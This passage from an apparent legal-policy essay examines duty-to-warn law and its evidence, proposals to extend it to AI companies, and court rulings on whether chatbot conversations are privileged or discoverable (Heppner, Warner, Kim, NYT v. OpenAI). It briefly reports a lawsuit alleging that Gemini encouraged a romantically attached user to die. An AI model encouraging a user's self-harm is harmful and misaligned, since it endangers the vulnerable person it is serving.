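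That objection is convincing for Chase, whose treatment had presumably collapsed by then, but less convincing for future patients. If Dieter could testify, her last session with Chase would also have been an interrogation, without his knowledge. The same problem would arise if a company let its AI agent keep a flagged user talking to learn more for the police.

Other federal appeals courts are split. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had threatened during therapy to murder his supervisor, and the Sixth Circuit refused to create a "dangerous patient" exception to the privilege. The Tenth Circuit had accepted such an exception in 1998, allowing testimony if the threat was serious and disclosure had been the only way to avert harm. The Fifth Circuit has declined to decide the question. State law can also differ from federal law. California's legislature removed the privilege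 where a therapist reasonably believes that a patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. The same threat could be privileged in a federal court in San Francisco but not in a state court there.

A therapist in a state with a duty to protect may have to warn Anna, but under *Chase* a federal court in the Ninth Circuit would not hear the therapist's account of the session. The Uniform Mediation Act almost reverses this, since it creates no duty to warn her but lets a court hear the threat. The therapist's rule protects Anna better because a warning reaches her before she is hurt. That rule also gives her husband a reason to stay in treatment.

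For AI services, *Chase* suggests that lawmakers could require or permit a warning without making the rest of the conversation available to prosecutors. At present a provider's warning can easily lead to a warrant for the whole transcript.

### Do duties to warn save lives?

A duty to warn could prevent murders by alerting victims, or cause them by discouraging dangerous people from seeking treatment. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, tried to measure the net effect by comparing American states' homicide rates from 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, his model was:

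log(homicide rate) = α × duty + β × permission + controls + state effect + year effect

"Duty" equals 1 if a state required warnings in a given year and 0 otherwise, and "permission" is coded the same way. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes nationwide rises and falls in crime. The controls include unemployment, police spending and drug use, and Edwards also allowed each state to have its own trend. The number α estimates how much a state's homicide rate after it imposed a duty differed from the rate the model would predict without one.

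The estimate was an *increase* in homicides of about 5%. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), the published version, gives the same percentage, equal to 0.4 more homicides per 100,000 people a year. The increase was larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws were the cause, since patients usually threaten people they know. Laws that only permitted a warning had no statistically significant effect. He also tested for an effect on car theft, larceny and robbery, which the duty shouldn't change, and found few significant results.

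These checks strengthen the finding, but it still has several weaknesses. Edwards had no data on what happened in therapy, so he couldn't observe anyone avoiding treatment or hiding violent thoughts. The period also includes the crack epidemic, which hit states at different times, and he had to measure drug use with federal cocaine arrests for some years and drug-related deaths for others. His coding of the laws is also open to dispute, because he counted Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina as likely to impose a duty when their courts had only indicated that they would.

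Another difficulty is that states adopted these laws in different years, so the model partly compares late adopters with states that already had a duty. If the effect grows over time, as Edwards thought it might, that comparison can distort the estimated average effect.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise all homicides by 5%. He replies that the affected group is larger, because it includes people whom the laws kept away from treatment. That's possible, but he didn't measure how many there were.

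His later work also points to harm. Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, estimated that teenage suicides were about 9% higher in states with these laws, but found no such effect among adults. It isn't obvious why a duty to report threats against *others* would affect teenage suicides but not adult ones. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, studied liability for patients' suicides instead, and found signs that extending it to psychiatrists may do harm.

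Surveys offer some evidence that patients became more guarded. In a 1993 survey that Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But as Edwards acknowledges, therapists had reason to exaggerate the damage because the rule exposed them to lawsuits. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who had predicted in 1976 that the rule would be a disaster for psychotherapy, conceded eight years later that the damage was less serious than he had feared.

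Therapists may also warn about many people who were never going to be violent. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) examined patients whose threats had led clinicians to notify someone. Arrests followed in 14% of cases. The other 86% were not necessarily false alarms. The warning may have worked, and clinicians had about half of the patients committed. Some violence also never leads to an arrest. Still, the study suggests that violence is hard to predict, even after a clinician has met the patient and taken the threat seriously.

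A broad duty can produce many reports. New York's 2013 law requires mental health professionals to report people they think are likely to cause harm, and it allows the police to remove those people's guns. According to MDedge, a medical news site, about 75,000 people ended up in the state's database. The law protects therapists who fail to report, as long as they acted in good faith, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain that number.

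This evidence is a good reason not to assume that imposing a duty to warn on AI companies would make people safer, especially if users who feared a police report moved to a service that nobody monitors. It does not prove that such duties cause more deaths than they prevent.

### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposed in April 2026 that American courts adapt *Tarasoff* to AI companies. One of her examples was the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had suspended months before the shooting without telling the police. Lior would start with a narrow duty that covers conversations the company's software has already flagged as dangerous. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (May 2026), she described the trigger more exactly as an automated flag followed by human review. Depending on the case,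 the company might then restrict the account, or alert the authorities or an emergency contact.

She argues that the duty fits AI companies better than therapists in one respect. A therapist who gives a warning has to break strict professional confidentiality, while AI companies in the United States owe their users much weaker confidentiality. The duty would also let judges ask whether a company acted reasonably, a familiar question in negligence law, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective "product".

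Weak confidentiality would make a duty easy to impose, but not necessarily wise. People confide in chatbots regardless of their legal protection, and a legislature may later decide that those confidences deserve more. It is also uncertain whether a provider has the special relationship with its users that Tarasoff relied on. A provider doesn't examine or treat its users, but it may have months of conversations with one of them and can cut off his access, which gives it a closer connection than the Berkeley police had in Tarasoff. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), suggests that a therapist's duty might be appropriate to the extent that someone uses a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist. But a company can't easily apply different rules to the same user when he switches from discussing his marriage to asking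 about his tax return.

#### Scale and unclear victims

Therapists see dozens of patients, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or vent their anger. Even a low error rate would produce many false reports, and the people reviewing flagged chats are not clinicians. Lior accepts this and relies on the narrow trigger to limit false reports. Human review should remove many obvious mistakes, but she doesn't specify how sure reviewers must be or what training they need. A court would have trouble judging reviewers by professional standards, because their profession doesn't yet exist. Mosk had the same worry about judging therapists' predictions.

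Many violent conversations have no identifiable target. The usual state rule would require a warning about the husband's threat to Anna, but perhaps not about a user who admired school shooters and never mentioned a school. Lior would let courts decide how specific a threat must be and whom the company should warn. The more specific a threat has to be, the more likely it is that the duty will miss attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

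Persistent memory could make victims easier to identify. The agent in the earlier example already had Anna's new address from her husband's email, whereas Moore had only a description of an unnamed woman. Old conversations might also show that the husband had bought a gun, or that he had made the same threat every month for a year and never acted on it. A reviewer who could search them would make better decisions, but would read much more about his private life. Lior's proposal doesn't specify how far a review should extend beyond the flagged conversation.

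#### Watching everyone or looking away

A company that is liable for missing threats has a reason to monitor more conversations. Lior warns that this could turn AI services into a surveillance system from which governments collect private information. It could also raise a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and a court might treat a company that is legally compelled to search its users' chats as acting for the government. She again proposes limiting the duty to what existing systems flag, so that companies needn't search for more. She expects companies to reassure users by making other conversations inaccessible to staff.

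That limit creates the opposite incentive. If only a flag and a human review trigger the duty, a company can avoid it by flagging less or by never having anyone read the flags. Lior replies that courts would probably reject such wilful blindness, now that the danger is well known. They might, but only by holding companies liable for what they *should* have known, as the *Tarasoff* majority did with therapists. That would make the duty broader than the one she proposes and bring back the pressure to monitor.

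Her other main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google the following March. According to the lawsuit, as Lior describes it, Gavalas had formed a romantic attachment to the company's Gemini chatbot, which encouraged him to die. Google's systems had flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior suggests that so many flags could support a duty. But she doesn't mention any employee reading them, and if none did, her narrow version of the duty would not have applied.

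A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to have people review the most serious flags within a set time, and by holding the companies liable if they fail to do what a competent reviewer would have done with the conversation. This rule wouldn't cover services that encrypt chats so the provider can't read them. It would also need a definition of "most serious", which companies currently write for themselves.

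### What American lawmakers have required

State legislatures have so far not extended *Tarasoff* to AI companies. The companion-chatbot laws in MultiState's survey require companies to direct users to help, but not to warn people whom users threaten.

Providers also choose for themselves when to make an emergency disclosure, which puts them in roughly the same position as therapists in the 17 permissive states, but without the training or the professional code. Judges may change this before legislators do, and the Gavalas case gives them one opportunity. Lior notes that courts are also considering whether OpenAI bears any responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to use his weapon most effectively.

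## United States v. Heppner: can a chatbot conversation be privileged?

A patient like Steven Chase may be able to keep his therapist's account of their sessions out of a federal trial, even after the therapist has warned the police. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of a federal court in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant could not protect his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. He knew of no earlier American case on the question (Rakoff, 2026).

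Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, former chairman of the publicly traded company GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports outlining what he might argue about the facts and the law in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. That November, FBI agents searched his home under a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

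The agents found the documents in Heppner's own home, so nobody needed to ask Anthropic for a copy. Even a service that cannot read its users' chats would not have protected the copies he kept at home.

### Claude's status and Anthropic's terms

Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential, and made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these three requirements, and perhaps all three.

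Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using a word processor than talking to someone, but he answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. Quoting the law professor Ira Robbins, he added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as the one between a client and a licensed lawyer who is subject to professional discipline.

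Mediation fits that description badly. States generally don't license mediators, and the Uniform Mediation Act protects what opponents say to each other even if they distrust one another. But the Act requires a human mediator, so it doesn't help Claude's users much.

Rakoff's other main reason was that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained its models on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. A client's confidential notes to his lawyer can be privileged, but Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Anthropic.

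Different contract terms could have met Rakoff's objection about confidentiality, but not the objection that Claude is not a lawyer. In Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), three lawyers at Milbank concluded that the stronger terms of business accounts would satisfy the confidentiality requirement. The rest of Rakoff's reasoning would still apply to employees who put legal questions to such a service on their own initiative. The lawyers also pointed out that prosecutors had quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing that it governed Heppner's account, and that Rakoff ruled before the defence could file a written reply. Consumer policies can govern some plans sold for professional use, including Claude Team and ChatGPT Pro, so a product's name is not a reliable guide to which terms apply.

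In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, law professors Roth and Wexler say they think Rakoff asked too much of users. In their view, a client has to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation secret, but doesn't have to study an online service's technical fine print. The law even protects a client who confides in an impostor, if the client reasonably believed the impostor was a lawyer. They add that training AI on conversations is unlikely to reveal an identified person's confession to a stranger.

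That answer works well for training, but less well for the company's broad right to disclose chats. The privilege also requires that the parties actually kept the communication confidential. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' reviewers had read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they prove it, they will have shown that the conversations weren't private even though users expected them to be.

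Rakoff considered Heppner's purpose a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they hadn't told him to use it, so Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If the lawyers had directed him to use it, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent, whose conversations with the client can be privileged. A short email telling Heppner to use Claude might therefore have changed much of the analysis, though the privacy policy would have been the same. Sharing the reports with his lawyers afterwards made no difference, because an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer.

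### Work product, and the opposite result in Michigan

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which is separate from the attorney-client privilege. It protects material prepared for litigation and doesn't require a conversation with a lawyer. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it covers only what lawyers prepare or ask someone else to prepare. He was willing to assume that Heppner had made the reports in anticipation of litigation. But Heppner had made them on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the reports had affected their strategy but didn't reflect it when he made them.

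Roth and Wexler call this a mistake. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", which plainly includes the party. The criminal rule protects documents "made by the defendant". Rakoff answered that the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, whereas the FBI had seized these papers under a warrant. Roth and Wexler's reading is convincing for civil cases, although the Fifth Circuit has refused to protect material that clients prepare. It would have helped Heppner less. They accept that the government could still have carried out its search and might have shown a substantial need for the documents.

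On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a woman's use of ChatGPT. Sohyon Warner had sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she had a lawyer at first but represented herself after their relationship broke down. Gilbarco demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

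Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused Gilbarco's request, for reasons set out in The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*. Gilbarco had missed the discovery deadline. It was also trying to find out how Warner analysed her own case, which work product protects. Using ChatGPT did not waive that protection, because only disclosure to an adversary, or something close to it, would. AI programs, Patti wrote, "are tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his warning that if uploading information were enough to waive protection, hardly any modern drafting software would be safe to use.

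The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Patti decided only the work-product question, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) explains, and Rakoff did not use the privacy policy to reject Heppner's work-product claim. A provider's terms could therefore defeat the attorney-client privilege but leave work-product protection intact. Warner also had no lawyer, so a rule that protected only lawyers' work would have given her no protection. Oddly, a person without a lawyer may therefore have more protection than one who has a lawyer but prepares on his own initiative.

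If Anna's husband represented himself in the divorce and asked his agent for the best arguments for keeping the house, *Warner* would help him keep the answer from Anna's lawyer. It would not protect "If Anna gets the house, I'll kill her" or months of complaints about the marriage, because he didn't write those to prepare his case. Daily Journal's *California's companion chatbot law may be creating discoverable records* warns that companion apps are producing a new kind of intimate evidence for family courts, and that no recognised privilege covers it.

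Later decisions in civil cases have mostly followed *Warner*. In March 2026, in *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado treated another self-represented plaintiff's chatbot exchanges as work product. Roth and Wexler note that this part of the ruling may not be binding, because the defendant had asked only which AI program the plaintiff used. In June a New York state court stopped Alpha Tech Lending from getting ChatGPT prompts, uploads and outputs directly from OpenAI. They belonged to its former president, who was also representing himself. The company intended to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

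A jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and other charges on 7 May (U.S. Department of Justice, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503*, 2025). It is unclear how much the Claude documents mattered. Rakoff had ruled that prosecutors could read them, but he suggested at the February hearing that using them at trial could be problematic (Law360, *USA v. Heppner*). *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Bruce Kelly, 2026) reported on 22 October that Heppner had hired new lawyers ahead of his sentencing. Federal defendants normally can't appeal until after sentencing, and no appeals court appears to have reviewed the privilege ruling.

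### United States v. Kim: a warrant for ChatGPT prompts

Richard Kim's case in the same New York court raised the question that *Heppner* had not addressed, because prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI, the provider, to produce his ChatGPT prompts. Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, was charged with misleading investors and misappropriating their money.

On 15 June 2026 Kim's lawyers asked the court to block the subpoena to OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reported that they argued it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal both work product and the substance of Kim's conversations with them. Like Heppner's lawyers, they told the court that the chats were connected with their client's legal advice. Judge Lorna Schofield ordered OpenAI not to respond while she considered the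 motion.

A week later she rejected the privilege challenge. Her ruling doesn't necessarily mean the prompts were unprivileged. Roth and Wexler explain that privilege doesn't stop the government from seizing material under a valid warrant, and courts have consistently refused to let customers block such warrants before a provider complies. Privilege can still limit what investigators read afterwards. A judge may appoint an outside lawyer to remove protected documents, or a separate government team may keep them from the prosecutors.

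This sequence is risky for users. A mediator who receives a subpoena can object before anyone outside the mediation sees any notes, but with ChatGPT, the company may hand over everything before the user can argue about which parts investigators should ignore. Kim at least learned of the warrant in time to object.

### When a non-lawyer's help is necessary

Roth and Wexler argue that courts don't need a new privilege to protect some chatbot conversations. The attorney-client privilege already covers some exchanges with non-lawyers whose help the client needs to get legal advice. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), concerned an accountant who worked for a law firm. The appeals court compared him to an interpreter for a lawyer and a foreign client who could not otherwise understand each other. The court required the helper to be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation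 between lawyer and client.

Rakoff also cited *Kovel*, but he treated the lawyer's direction as decisive. Roth and Wexler reply that the test has never depended on who chose the helper. The *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer sends a client to and one the client brings along. In 2005, a court protected notes that a client had written in Farsi to help him talk to his lawyer, even though his son-in-law was in the room to interpret.

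On this view, a client could claim privilege if he used a chatbot to organize a confused history before meeting his lawyer, or to put an idea in terms the lawyer would understand. He would have to show that he reasonably considered this help necessary, perhaps with a sworn statement from the lawyer. Asking the chatbot for a second opinion would not always qualify. Roth and Wexler are especially concerned about people whose overworked public defenders may not have time to do the research themselves. They don't claim that Heppner would have won, since his exchanges with the chatbot may not have been necessary to his lawyers' work.

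They also reject a more generous theory that a chatbot is a tool like Google Docs, and that any confidential use of it to prepare for a lawyer is protected. People use chatbots to learn things as well as to write down what they already think. If the tool theory were right, a client would have more secrecy with a chatbot than with a human accountant.

The necessity argument is right about who may choose the helper, but it may protect few conversations. Some courts have said that the helper must be nearly indispensable and convenience isn't enough. In *Kovel* the lawyer lacked a skill, whereas a public defender usually lacks time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting. That's true, but their reasoning would make almost any useful help "necessary" for a busy lawyer. The test also requires a lawyer for the chatbot to assist. People without a lawyer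 must rely on work-product protection, and someone who confides in an agent about his marriage with no lawsuit in mind has neither protection.

### Altman's call for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In June 2025 he wrote on X that society might need "something like 'AI privilege'", because talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI has been less protective in court. In August 2026 it argued that a user could not sue over her privacy because she had accepted terms warning that it might disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). OpenAI can consistently want a new law while relying on the present one, but if judges accept its defence, its users will find it harder to claim that their chats were confidential.

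Robbins, whom Rakoff quoted, argued against such a privilege in November 2025. He reasoned that courts are entitled to everyone's evidence and make exceptions only for relationships that society has strong reasons to protect. A chatbot is a commercial product with no such relationship to its users, and its owner can change the terms. People also use it for so many purposes that judges could not realistically work out afterwards which conversations deserved protection. He thought the privilege would mainly benefit AI companies, which could use it to keep their systems from scrutiny.

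That last danger depends on who controls the privilege, and a statute could deny providers the right to invoke it. His point about the variety of uses is harder to answer. The usual defence of privileges is that courts lose little evidence, because people would not have spoken without the promise of secrecy. That defence is weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them without any privilege. Some may not realise how exposed they are and would say less if they did, but nobody knows how many.

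### Arizona's one-sentence bill

The single operative sentence of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with AI privileged if the person "would have been entitled to privileged communication" when seeking the same advice from a human professional.

Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, is a Republican lawyer who uses AI in his own practice. He argued that people need to lay out all the facts, including things they may have done wrong, to get good medical or legal advice (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). He deliberately left the details to the courts because he thought a part-time legislature could not keep up with AI.

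The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February, six days after Rakoff published his opinion. A Senate committee held it on 11 March without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

The bill would have removed Rakoff's objection that Claude is not a lawyer. It left open whether the chatbot's terms also had to promise confidentiality, so a judge might still have ruled against Heppner because of the privacy policy. It also had no exceptions of its own. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026), the existing privileges cover lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals, and the behavioural health privilege does not apply when a client's condition indicates a clear and imminent danger to himself or others.

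A judge would therefore have had to decide which professional the chatbot was replacing. If Anna's husband typed his threat while asking how to cope with the divorce, the judge might compare the chatbot to a therapist and apply the danger exception. If he was asking who would get the house, the judge would compare it to a lawyer, whose privilege has different exceptions. If he was only venting, he was not seeking professional advice. Ruth and Paul might also have gained no protection for their AI mediation, because people go to a mediator to reach a settlement and not necessarily for advice.

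### What a new privilege could copy from mediation

The Uniform Mediation Act settles much of what Arizona left open. It specifies the setting in which the privilege applies, who holds it, and what the exceptions are.

A mediation usually has a recognisable start, such as a court's referral or a signed agreement. Lawmakers could copy this by protecting a session that a user opens for a stated purpose, such as preparing to meet a lawyer. They could also protect every conversation on a service that offers only legal help or therapy. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable boundary. In one evening the husband might ask it about a lasagne recipe, the tax on selling a house and how to stop thinking about Anna, and he could make the threat while discussing any of these.

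Persistent memory would make it even harder to tell what is protected. If the agent used something from a protected session to write an ordinary email a week later, a judge would have to decide whether the memory entry was still privileged. The provider could keep a separate memory for protected sessions, as it could for a caucus, but users would still have to choose the protected mode in advance. A person in sudden distress probably wouldn't think to do that, and someone planning a fraud could use the mode for everything.

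Only the user should hold the privilege, since a provider with its own veto could use it as the lawyers in *Cassel* did. But the provider has the records and receives the demand for them, so the statute would have to require it to notify the user and withhold the records until a judge had ruled, much as professional standards expect mediators to do. This requirement would matter even more when the user is not a party to the lawsuit, like those whose chats the plaintiffs sought in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*.

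Making the user the only holder of the privilege creates another problem, because in mediation both sides have a say in waiving it. Paul's chats may contain things Ruth told him in confidence or messages he pasted in, and he could waive the privilege over all of it without asking her.

The exceptions are the easiest part to copy. A court could admit threats of violence, conversations used to plan or hide a crime, and evidence for claims against the provider. Roth and Wexler agree that courts should keep access to some prompts, such as those in which a suspect in recent Florida killings allegedly asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime.

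It is less obvious how the law should treat confessions to *past* crimes. The Uniform Act generally protects them to help people settle disputes, and similar reasoning could justify protecting a confession that a user types while preparing a defence or seeking treatment. That reasoning is hard to apply to a confession typed between requests for recipes, because keeping it secret would deprive a jury of evidence without helping anyone settle a dispute, get legal advice or recover from an illness.

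Lawmakers can also reduce the risk by limiting what companies keep. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally bar companies from keeping them for more than two years. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported that the bill was before an Assembly committee in November. These limits would not stop a court from demanding a log that still existed, and many divorces are over within two years.

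## The New York Times v. OpenAI: stored conversations under court order

A court can also forbid a company to delete its logs, as happened in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and other publishers later joined the Times. The publishers accuse the companies of building their AI from millions of news articles (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also want to prove that ChatGPT repeats those articles to its users. The best evidence is in ChatGPT's conversations with users, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the dispute.

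### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its conversation logs. She refused, but asked whether the company could anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, or store them separately. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would save those chats without an order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that it was deleting a great many.

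On 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order expressly covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. Pressing "delete" still removed a chat from the user's screen, but OpenAI now had to keep a copy.

The two sides later agreed to narrow the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the copies it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to go on saving logs from accounts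 linked to websites that the publishers had named. The agreement sets no date for destroying the saved copies. OpenAI may therefore still hold a chat that someone in Boston deleted in July 2025, but probably not one that someone in London deleted the same day.

The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for, among other things, continuing to delete logs after May 2025. They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in a sample they had chosen, because the originals were gone. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Users cannot find out which chats survived. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI destroyed evidence,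 though some of the users concerned had presumably asked it to delete their chats.

### Twenty million conversations, and 88 million more

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million. The National Law Review reports that they accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of its logs. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it also excluded deleted and temporary chats.

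In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, stripped of identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. By then the publishers were also asking for deleted chats, according to Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026).

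On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. Their number matches the combined size of two sets, of 78 million and 10 million, that the News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had already de-identified for its own use. The conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they are a good place to look for copying.

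Some accounts give a figure of 108 million, which is the total of the 20 million and the 88 million. Christakis, in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that the demand grew to "a further 108 million de-identified conversations in all", which could mean an addition or a total. The number of different conversations may be slightly lower than 108 million, because the same chat could appear in more than one set.

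### Why strangers' chats counted as evidence

OpenAI argued that a conversation containing none of the publishers' work was irrelevant. Wang disagreed because OpenAI's defence is that training on the articles was "fair use", which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the originals. Without the conversations that don't repeat an article, a judge couldn't tell whether ChatGPT repeats one once in a hundred chats or once in ten million. Those conversations also show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper.

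On privacy, Wang relied on OpenAI's months of work removing identifying details and on a protective order that already restricted what the publishers could do with the material. OpenAI had not explained why these safeguards were inadequate. She also pointed to a California case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI objects that Anthropic was willing to produce them, and that another company's choice shouldn't bind OpenAI's users.

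OpenAI had also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), a case about wiretapped phone calls. By the News Plaintiffs' summary of the ruling, Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people on those calls, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

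The safeguards offer some protection, but software can remove a name, a phone number and an address and still leave a story that identifies someone. If Anna's husband had written that his wife taught the cello at the only music school in town and wanted to keep the dog, a neighbour would recognise them both. In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) cited a law-review article by Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation.

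In its first attempt at production, OpenAI redacted too much, using an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions across the sample. Wang told the company to redo the work and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Heavy redaction protects the person who wrote a conversation well, but it makes the conversation useless as evidence.

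The users weren't parties to the case and had almost no part in it. OpenAI could hardly consult 20 million people about chats from which it had removed their names. When one user tried to join the case in June 2025 to challenge the preservation order, Wang refused. OpenAI argued for its users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons to withhold evidence in a case that could cost it a great deal of money, so a judge had grounds to discount that argument. In a mediation, each party holds the privilege personally. The court could have appointed a lawyer to represent only the users, which would have cost little compared with the rest of the litigation.

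Still, the danger to any one user was small, because the publishers' lawyers were looking for newspaper text, not details of users' private lives. A demand for one named person's history is much more invasive. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager, R.K.C., who sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Anna's lawyer could ask for her husband's chats in the same way, with his name still attached.

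*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial. Whatever he decides about copyright, other litigants can already see from the preservation and production orders what they can ask for.

### How the police get a conversation

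The main American statute on government access is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind. Its text doesn't mention chatbots.

Where the Act applies, a company that serves the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of its users' communications unless an exception allows it. Police can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as the user's name, payment method and connection times. They need a court order for most other account records, and must support the request with specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. They usually need a warrant for the conversation itself.

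That last rule comes partly from the Constitution. The Act's wording lets police obtain messages more than 180 days old without a warrant if they notify the user. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email of any age, and large providers have generally insisted on one since. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that prompts deserve the same protection. It says OpenAI explicitly accepts the warrant requirement, but thinks Anthropic could be more precise.

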